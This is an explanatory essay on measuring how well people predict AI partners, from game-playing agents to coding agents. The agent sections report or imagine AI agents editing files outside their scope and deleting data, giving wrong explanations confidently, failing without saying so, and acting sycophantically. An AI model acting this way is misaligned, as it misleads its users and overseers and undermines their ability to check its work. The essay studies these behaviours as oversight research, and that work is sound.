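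The relation between consecutive moves tracked the ratings best, but the researchers fitted a curve to it and a straight line to the other measures, which gave it an advantage. Among the other agents, variety of moves tracked the ratings better than people's scores with the agent did. An agent may use many kinds of move and still be predictable if it has an obvious reason for each. Siu and colleagues expect people to prefer repetitive partners in some other kinds of work, such as manufacturing.

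The random agent distorts several results. People rated it lowest, and it lost so early that it rarely had the chance to play a card that its information showed would fail. Including it therefore makes people appear to prefer agents that make this mistake more often.

Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent's teamwork rating would fall by 9 points out of 35 if it discarded playable cards on one percentage point more of its turns. But the non-random agents did this on no more than about 0.5 percent of turns, so the size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate extends well beyond the differences they observed. The agents differed in many other ways, so the correlation cannot show that the discards caused the low ratings.

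The button recorded people's reactions to individual moves. Thirteen percent of the presses that followed a discard came after the agent discarded a card that its information showed was playable, and 43 percent of those that followed a played card came after it played one that its information showed would fail. In games between AIs, the non-random agents made each of these mistakes on at most about 1 percent of turns, so people were probably reacting to the mistakes. Many of the other presses may have followed sound moves that people did not understand.

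A player who has learned that the agent wastes cards may expect a questionable move and still press the button. A button marked "I did not expect that" would measure prediction better, although it would miss surprises that people didn't report. Because the researchers combined six ratings, their results don't show which measures specifically tracked "I understand the bot's intentions". They also don't show whether people who agreed with that statement were right, since nobody had to predict a move.

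### Correlations across agents and across people

Each feature measured in games between AIs has one value per agent. The 241 participants produced 482 sets of ratings, but for these features the ratings can be compared across only eight agents, or seven without the random one. With so few agents, a single unusual one can reverse a correlation, as the random agent did for variety of moves.

A correlation across agents can also be very different from one across people. In an invented example, three AI cooks receive average predictability ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and players predict the cooks' moves correctly 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time. Across the three cooks, average ratings and accuracy correlate perfectly. Among the players who worked with any one cook, the standard deviation is 1.5 for ratings and ten percentage points for accuracy, and the two are uncorrelated. Pooling all the players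 would give a correlation of about 0.30.

Averaging ratings over many players cancels out their personal habits, such as avoiding the ends of the scale. The averages could therefore help a developer choose the more predictable of two agents, even though an individual rating would not help a trainer decide who needs more practice. Among players with the same agent, those who predict it better could even give it lower ratings, because people who pay close attention to the AI cook may also notice more of its unexpected actions.

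The relation between two measures can also differ between individuals. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Situation awareness fell by about 20 percent overall as workload rose, but for 30 percent of participants it did not correlate with either of two workload measures. Testing whether the relation between ratings and accuracy also varies between people would require several ratings and many probes from each person.

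### Four combinations of rating and accuracy

A person's rating and accuracy can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| Perceived predictability | Prediction accuracy | What it means for the person |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | They can plan around the AI and start their own part early. They still need to notice if its behaviour changes. |
| Low | High | They wait and check more than they need to, and may avoid a useful AI. Seeing their own results could help. |
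| Low | Low | They know that they cannot predict the AI, so they are likely to be slow and careful. They need practice or better information. |
| High | Low | They act on wrong forecasts and see little reason to check them. |

A high self-rating is dangerous when combined with low accuracy. The pilot of Asiana flight 214 was in roughly this position when he assumed that the autothrottle was still controlling his speed. McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, considers people who have poor awareness but high confidence in it the worst case, because they are likely to make the most errors in their decisions.

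Overconfidence can be worse than underconfidence because waiting loses at most the time a right forecast would have saved, while the loss from a collision has no such limit. In the earlier example of two cooks about to meet, moving early on a right forecast saves two seconds and a collision loses six, so moving early is worthwhile only if the forecast is right more than 75 percent of the time. The underconfident player loses more in this example. A player who is right 90 percent of the time but always waits gives up an average of 1.2 seconds per meeting, while one who is right 70 percent of the time and always moves early loses an average of 0.4 seconds.

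The 75 percent threshold is also a reasonable definition of "high" accuracy in this kitchen. With a median split, half the players would count as accurate even if none predicted well enough to benefit from moving early.

### When the rating rises and accuracy does not

In another invented example, a new display shows players what the AI cook is planning. Their mean answer to "How well can you predict the AI?" rises from 4.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but they correctly forecast which of two pots the AI will use 62 percent of the time both with and without the display.

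The display may have given players false confidence. A screen full of arrows looks informative, so players may feel that they understand the cook just because they have something to look at. A control group with random arrows, like the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment, would show whether the content of the display matters.

If the researcher hid the display during the probes, players may instead be right that they can predict the cook better when the arrows are on screen. The researcher could test this by asking half of the probes with the display visible.

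Players might also have improved without the accuracy figure showing it. If each condition had only 200 forecasts, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly ten points, even if the forecasts were independent. If reruns of the agent showed that nobody could score more than 64 percent, there would be almost no room to improve. Their forecasts might have improved when the display was right and got worse when it was wrong, which the researcher could check by scoring those cases separately. Or the rating might reflect better knowledge of the cook's route, which a question about pots would not measure.

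Players might also have become better at telling which of their forecasts to trust. Their overall accuracy would still be 62 percent, but they could act on the forecasts they were sure of and wait on the others. To detect this, the researcher has to ask about confidence at each probe, because neither the mean rating nor the overall accuracy can show it.

### Asking for confidence at each probe

In McGuinness's method, QUASA, people judge whether a statement about the situation is true or false, then rate their confidence in that answer on a five-point scale from very low to very high. The researcher can then compare confidence with accuracy for each answer, instead of comparing test scores with an overall impression formed after the game.

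The simplest summary is the bias score, which is the average confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. A positive score means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Participants have to give their confidence as a number, because "very high" has no agreed percentage. For a choice between two pots, the researcher can ask for confidence on a scale from 50 percent (a guess) to 100 percent (certainty). McGuinness describes a 1997 study that used this scale with drivers. Older drivers answered slightly fewer questions correctly than younger ones and were clearly overconfident, while the younger drivers' confidence was closer to their accuracy.

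Suppose 50 players each make 40 forecasts for the kitchen with the new display. They choose from only three levels of confidence, which keeps the table short. The last two columns show two possible results, both with 1,240 of the 2,000 forecasts correct (62 percent).

| Confidence | Forecasts | Correct if confidence is uninformative | Correct if confidence is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 496 (62%) | 400 (50%) |
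| 70% | 600 | 372 (62%) | 360 (60%) |
| 90% | 600 | 372 (62%) | 480 (80%) |

Average confidence is 68 percent, so the bias score is six points in both cases. A calibration curve shows the difference by plotting the percentage of correct forecasts against confidence, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. If confidence is uninformative, the curve is flat at 62 percent, because players are no more accurate when they feel nearly certain than when they are guessing. If confidence is informative, the curve rises but lies below the diagonal at 70 and 90 percent confidence, so players are still overconfident but know which of their forecasts are better.

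Whether players' confidence is informative affects how well they can work with the cook. Suppose players move early only when they are 90 percent confident. If their confidence is informative, they gain an average of 0.4 seconds each time they move early, because they are right 80 percent of the time, which is above the 75 percent threshold. If it is uninformative, they lose about one second. The Brier score, for which lower is better, also differs: 0.226 for informative confidence and 0.267 for uninformative. Players with uninformative confidence would do better by always answering "50 percent", which would score 0.25.

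With this many forecasts, each percentage in the table has a margin of error of at least three to four points. A curve for one player would have only 12 to 16 forecasts at each level, too few to say much about that person.

True-or-false probes also show whether people tend to accept or reject statements when they are unsure. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2017) measure this tendency separately from actual and perceived awareness. They call it "bias", but it is different from McGuinness's bias score.

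Suppose players judge 40 statements such as "The AI cook is about to use the right pot", half of them true. One player accepts 18 of the true statements and 12 of the false ones. Another accepts 8 of the true statements and 2 of the false ones. Both have 26 correct answers, but the first often expects moves that don't happen, and in a narrow kitchen will often step aside for no reason. The second misses many moves that do happen, and will have more collisions.

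### The case for ratings

Green and colleagues note that many surveys need little preparation and work across different systems and missions, whereas good probes have to suit a particular job. They consider established rating scales sufficient for a system that may affect awareness but was not designed to improve it. For a system that is designed to improve awareness, they recommend objective measures and a comparison with the older system. A display that shows an AI's plans is meant to improve awareness, so this second recommendation applies to it.

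A stronger argument for self-ratings is that people act on what they believe. Someone who feels able to predict an AI will probably check it less and use it more, even if they are wrong. Their rating could therefore predict whether they rely on the AI or accept it, which a test of accuracy might not. *Measuring Situation Awareness* partly supports this. It treats self-ratings as people's judgements of their own awareness, and cites research suggesting that people need these judgements to be accurate to monitor automation well and respond when it fails.

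These studies don't establish the claim. Siu and colleagues also asked people which of two agents they preferred, trusted more and found more predictable, but these are ratings too. Participants played with the agents they were assigned, so the study didn't show which one they would have chosen to keep using. Green and colleagues report that SART scores predict overall mission performance only weakly, though performance is not the same as reliance.

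A direct test of whether ratings of predictability forecast reliance would let players choose one of two AI cooks for a final round that pays them for each soup, and would record how often they move before the cook has shown which way it is going. The ratings are useful if they forecast these choices better than the score and a general question about how good a partner the cook was. If they add nothing, they may only measure how much people liked the cook. Even a rating that predicts reliance perfectly cannot show whether the reliance is justified, because a player with false confidence will also rely on the AI.

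### What a study should report

A study that combines ratings with a test should report the following:

- the exact wording of the rating question, when people answered it, and whether they already knew their score
- prediction accuracy, with the baseline, the ceiling and the number of forecasts
- whether any display of the AI's plans was visible during the probes, and separate results for each condition if it was visible for only some of them
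- the number of forecasts and the percentage correct at each level of confidence, along with the bias score
- the correlation between ratings and accuracy among people who worked with the same agent, and separately across the agents' averages, with the number of agents
- how many people were confident enough to act on their forecasts but not accurate enough to benefit from doing so

If a study has only ratings, its authors should call the result perceived predictability and not situation awareness.

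## Predicting language-model assistants and agents

The AI cook in Overcooked has six possible actions and follows the same policy in every game. An assistant built on a language model can write any text, and an agent can also edit files, run commands and use other software for long stretches without supervision. People who use them still rely on predictions of what they will do. For example, a programmer who gives a coding agent a job expects it to stay within the right files, stop if something important is unclear, and report a failure.

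### What changes when the partner is a language model

As with the news summaries discussed earlier, a test question has to be about a property of a language model's output, not its exact wording. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long texts and code often have no single correct answer, so two people reading the same output must be able to agree on whether it has the property.

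People also lose the chance to correct their forecasts on long tasks. An Overcooked player sees every step and can revise their guess five times a second. A developer who gives an agent a half-hour task and turns to something else makes one forecast for the whole run. The developer could watch instead, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them.

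A language model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, including the system prompt, the text that configures it before the user's first message. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) note in *Neural Transparency* that changing the prompt can drastically alter a chatbot's personality, and that the same prompt can produce different behaviour in different versions of a model. A forecast therefore applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and conversation so far. Experience with the same model under other instructions may not carry over.

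Even if none of this changes, a second run may have a different result. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible sources of such differences: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's plan from one run to the next. Pure randomness limits how well anyone can forecast a run. The user can reduce ambiguity by rewriting the instructions. If the agent settles on a plan early and shows it, the user may be able to forecast the rest of that run much better.

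### The human generalisation function

People often decide whether to use a language model for a new task based on how it did on a different one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to make this judgement the human generalisation function. It takes one question and the model's answer to it, and returns the person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

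Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The survey didn't name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about how a model would do on the other, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs where it would and asked mostly about those.

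People's changes of belief were fairly predictable. BERT, a small, older language model, ranked a question pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A program that used only whether the first answer was right reached 60 percent. BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from errors. The average predicted probability of a changed belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

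A more capable model can do worse if it leads people to generalise wrongly. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The user concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly assumes that the second can do all three. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user gives the second model all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model is therefore the worse choice if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good.

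The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight models, and compared these estimates with the models' answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. They then gave wrong answers 99 times the weight of right ones, to represent a user who relies on a model only when at least 99 percent sure its answer is right. With this weighting, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest, 0.392.

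With that weighting, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong. The figures mean that people would have given both models a little over a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly, with GPT-4's chance perhaps one or two points higher. That difference is small for a comparison based on 500 pairs of questions and reported without margins of error. The score is also an average over the wrong answers, so making fewer errors barely improves it. If someone used both models for the same questions, the one that made fewer errors would still be safer. Nobody in the study chose whether to use a model. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse when people use it, but the scores don't establish that GPT-4 did.

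No one appears to have repeated the study with models from 2025 or 2026. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, one of the researchers suggests that people may get better at generalising as they gain experience with language models, which the team planned to study. If people do improve, both the models and the beliefs in the 2024 data are out of date.

Related work from 2026 gives some reason to think the problem persists. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) carried their expectations of an AI from one task into the next, although the study defined rational behaviour as starting afresh. Some carry-over seems reasonable, since a system that is poor at one task is often poor at similar ones. But it leads to wrong predictions when a model's abilities don't go together as a person's would. *This human study did not involve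 human subjects* (2026) describes earlier research in which models could define a concept such as metaphor but often failed to recognise examples of it. Someone who had seen only the definition would overestimate the model's ability to recognise examples.

### Forecasting a chatbot's traits

Karny and colleagues had 80 people write a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before they talked to it, they forecast where it would fall on eight scales, such as from unempathetic to empathetic or from sycophantic to honest. (A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them too readily.)

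The researchers did not measure these traits from the chatbot's replies. They used the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. For empathy, the procedure was as follows:

1. A language model wrote pairs of opposite system prompts, one calling for compassion and the other for detachment, along with 40 situations such as a friend losing a job.
2. The chatbot's model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responded to the situations under both kinds of prompt. A third model rated the responses, and the researchers kept those that showed the intended trait.
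3. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the detached responses from those for the compassionate ones. The result is a direction in the network's activations that stands for empathy.
4. They measured how far the activations at the end of a participant's prompt lay along that direction. With **a** for those activations and **b** for the direction, this is **a**·**b** / ‖**b**‖. They then rescaled the results to run from −1 to 1.

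Karny and colleagues split each scale into its two ends, which gave 16 traits, and could analyse 15. Forecasts correlated with the scores on all 15, and the correlation for empathy was 0.68. But on 11 of them the forecasts were significantly too high or too low. People expected more empathy, encouragement, honesty and factual accuracy, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. The researchers call this a pronounced optimism bias.

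The number of errors is partly a result of counting the two ends of some scales separately. Someone who expects too much honesty will usually also expect too little sycophancy, which is the other end of the same scale. The same is true of funny and serious, and of casual and formal, so six of the 11 errors amount to three.

It is also doubtful that these were overestimates. Participants decided for themselves what a 10 meant, while a score of 1 meant the strongest result from prompts that a language model had written to be as extreme as possible. A score of zero also need not correspond to a neutral chatbot. If the zero point for humour was off, everyone could appear to have expected too funny a chatbot. Correlations don't depend on the units or the zero point, so there is firmer evidence that people can tell, to some extent, which prompts will produce more of a trait.

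The researchers checked the scores against prompts that a language model had written to express a trait at five levels. The intended level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy, but 56 to 57 percent for sycophancy and encouragement and only 34 percent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a participant's forecast could look wrong just because their prompt was long.

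The more serious problem is that the scores describe the network before the conversation starts, while a forecast that a chatbot will be honest is about what it will say. The platform saved the conversations, but the researchers compared the forecasts only with the activation scores. One participant reported that the chatbot gave false information after the scores had shown a low priority for honesty, but this is a single anecdote. A better standard would be to have each chatbot respond several times to the same situations, and have people who hadn't seen its prompt rate the responses on the forecasters' scale. Researchers could then treat the activation score as a second forecast and compare its accuracy with people's.

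About half of the participants saw a diagram of their chatbot's scores before talking to the chatbot. Afterwards they trusted it slightly more than the others did (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7), but were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They had made their trait forecasts before seeing the diagram, so the study doesn't show whether seeing it first would have improved those forecasts.

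### The plan as a forecast

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into choosing settings, writing instructions and drafting a plan with the agent beforehand, and into reviewing the code afterwards.

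Much of the preparation depends on anticipating failures. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others divided the work into small pieces so that the agent had fewer decisions to make. One of them explained that a problem may have thousands of solutions, and an agent left to itself may choose one in the morning and another a few hours later. Dividing the work means the developer does not need to predict which solution the agent will choose.

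Several developers treated the agreed plan as a reliable guide to the agent's work, mainly during review, when they took a good plan as evidence of good code. One said they just looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. A plan used this way is like the arrows in Wang and colleagues' game, but Wang and colleagues had measured how often their arrows were right, while these developers had no such figure for their agents' plans.

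The interviews contain some reasons for doubt. One developer said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. Another estimated that the agent's explanations of its actions are wrong about 10 percent of the time, and said that it sounds just as confident when they are. A third found that after half an hour to an hour, the agent starts doing things nobody asked for.

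Dhanorkar and colleagues did not ask for forecasts or compare plans with what the agents did, so their study can't show whether relying on the plan is sensible. It may be sensible for the small tasks these developers mostly delegated. A researcher could test this by listing what a plan commits the agent to, such as which files it will change and which tests it will run, and checking each item against the log. The researcher would also need to count the logged actions that the plan did not mention, because an agent can carry out every item of its plan and also delete a database.

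### Checking code that looks right

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to do six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks that participants had to run in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

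Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but what they did often could not have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero.

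To think of that test, a participant had to suspect a problem with refunds. That suspicion could have come from knowing how agents fail or from reading the requirements carefully. There is some evidence for careful reading. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the researchers had planted the defects, so knowing how real agents fail might not have helped.

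A visible failure may have made people more suspicious for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and even if the cases were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 41 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive.

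One explanation is that people expected another error after seeing one, and stopped expecting it after a single success. The study can't confirm this because the researchers never asked what people expected. They asked only how confident people were in the finished solution after each task. A participant might have expected a defect, looked for it in the wrong place and ended up confident that there was none. Researchers could distinguish this from not expecting a defect by asking before each task, "How likely is it that the agent's code will break a requirement that the checks don't cover?" People who gave low answers and then missed defects would need a better idea of when the agent fails, while those who gave high answers and still missed them would need better ways of testing code.

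### A 20-task test for an agent

The following proposed test would directly measure what these studies left out. Its numbers are starting points. Before each of 20 tasks, people forecast whether a coding agent will do three things.

| Forecast | What counts as "yes" | A task that could bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Will it stop to ask? | It asks a question about the task and waits for an answer. Routine requests for permission don't count. | The instructions have two incompatible readings. |
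| Will it edit files outside the named folder? | A comparison of the project before and after the run shows a change elsewhere. | The cause of a bug is in a shared file. |
| Will it report a failure? | Its final message states that part of the task is not done or does not work. | The task needs a file that is missing. |

1. **Fix the set-up.** Record the version of the model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions. Work on a copy of the project that can do no harm, and restore it before every run.
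2. **Choose the tasks.** Mix ordinary tasks with some that could bring out each behaviour, and try them all first. If the agent never leaves the folder, anyone who always answers "no" will get a perfect score on that question.
3. **Let people learn.** Show everyone the same few runs on other tasks, then let them practise forecasting on a few more and see the results.
4. **Ask for forecasts.** Give people the instructions and the name of the folder, and ask: "If the agent did this task ten times, in how many runs would it stop to ask?" Ask the same about the other two behaviours. Don't reveal any results until the end.
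5. **Run each task ten times.** If the agent stops to ask, always send the same reply, such as "Do what you think is best", so that the run can continue.
6. **Score the forecasts.** Compare each one with how often the behaviour occurred, using the squared error described earlier. Keep the three behaviours separate, and compare each score with that of someone who always gives the average rate from the practice tasks.

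Ten runs are enough to tell a common behaviour from a rare one, but not for much more. If the agent stops to ask half the time, the margin of error on ten runs is about 31 percentage points. If it edits files outside the folder in 5 percent of runs, ten runs have a 60 percent chance of showing no such edit (0.95¹⁰). *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests more runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences, and edits outside the folder are a good candidate for these extra runs.

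When a researcher asks people whether an agent will report a failure, the forecast "no report" is right both when the agent succeeds and when it fails without saying so, although the second case is the one forecasters need to know about. The researcher should therefore also ask, "If the agent fails, will it say so in its final message?" Hidden tests should be used to identify the failed runs, and the answers should be scored only on those.

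The test can also measure how much a plan helps. After the first forecast, the researcher shows people the agent's plan and asks for a second forecast. Each plan comes from a single run, so the researcher has to score the second forecast against runs that continue from that plan. Much more accurate forecasts would support the developers who rely on plans, but greater confidence alone would not.

It would be useful to compare people's predictions with the agent's own forecast and with one from a model trained to make such forecasts. However, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models overestimate their ability to solve tasks and remain overconfident partway through long ones. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained models to read a single record of another model's reasoning and forecast how consistent its answers would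 be if it ran again. The trained models did better than strong language models that read the record without that training. If a trained forecaster did well on the 20 tasks and people with the same information did badly, the people would have room to improve.

### Repeating the test after an update

When a new version of the model comes out, the researcher first reruns the same 20 tasks and scores the old forecasts against the new results. This takes none of the participants' time and shows how much of what they knew still holds. If the old version is still available, the researcher should rerun it too, in case a change in the tools or the project caused any difference.

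Some differences will be due to chance. If the agent stopped to ask in three of ten runs before the update and six of ten after it, a difference at least that large would arise about 37 percent of the time even if the update had changed nothing. With 20 tasks and three behaviours, there are 60 such comparisons, and a few will look large by chance. Changes across all 20 tasks are more reliable evidence.

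The participants then make new forecasts, preferably on new tasks of the same kinds, because they may remember the old ones. Half of them first see a few runs by the new version, and the other half are told only that there has been an update. If the first group does much better, a short demonstration should accompany each update. If neither group does better than it would by forecasting the average rate every time, even though the old forecasts were good, people have to learn to predict the new version from scratch.

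### Consistent or adaptive behaviour

People can more easily learn to predict an agent that behaves consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in whether an agent succeeds, in the steps it takes and in what it costs to run. If success is inconsistent, users can't tell whether a second attempt will work. If the steps vary, they have trouble auditing the agent, and if the cost varies, they can't budget for it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found large differences between models over repeated runs of the same 50 tasks. One model's results varied on 18 percent of the tasks and another's on 46 percent, so unpredictability depends on the model as well as the task.

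But a perfectly consistent agent would treat every user alike, and users differ. Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study complained that agents can't infer what a human colleague would. One developer had to keep specifying Python even though that seemed obvious. An agent that learned this preference would save its user some typing and probably make fewer wrong guesses.

An agent can adapt to each user and still be predictable to that user. Suppose one agent stops to ask a question in a random half of its runs. Another always asks Ana, who likes to be consulted, and never asks Ben, who doesn't. If Ana and Ben use the second agent equally often, it also stops in half of its runs. Nobody can predict the first agent's stops better than chance, but Ana and Ben can each predict the second agent's stops perfectly in their own runs. When they work together, though, Ben's advice about the agent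 will mislead Ana, and if she takes over one of his projects, she may wait for a question the agent never asks.

An assistant can also adapt in ways that users like but shouldn't want. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models took users' side more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted them more. Users can easily predict that such a model will agree with them, but an agent that agrees with a mistaken plan doesn't help them find the mistake. A company that tuned its agent to users' ratings could end up with one that is highly rated and highly predictable because it agrees with users even when they are wrong.

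The best compromise is probably to keep some behaviour fixed and let the rest vary. An agent should handle folder boundaries, deletions and failure reports the same way for every user, because a wrong forecast about these can do serious damage. It can safely adapt which programming language it uses or how long its explanations are. It also helps if users can see what the agent has adapted to. One of the developers maintained a file of standing instructions for the agent and considered it their most important asset. A colleague can read such a file before taking over, but can't read the habits an agent has picked up from months of conversation.

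The 20-task test can check whether an agent keeps to this division. The researcher runs each task with two user histories, one from someone who wants to approve everything and one from someone who dislikes interruptions. It is fine for the number of questions to differ. If edits outside the folder or unreported failures also differ, the agent is adapting where it should be consistent.
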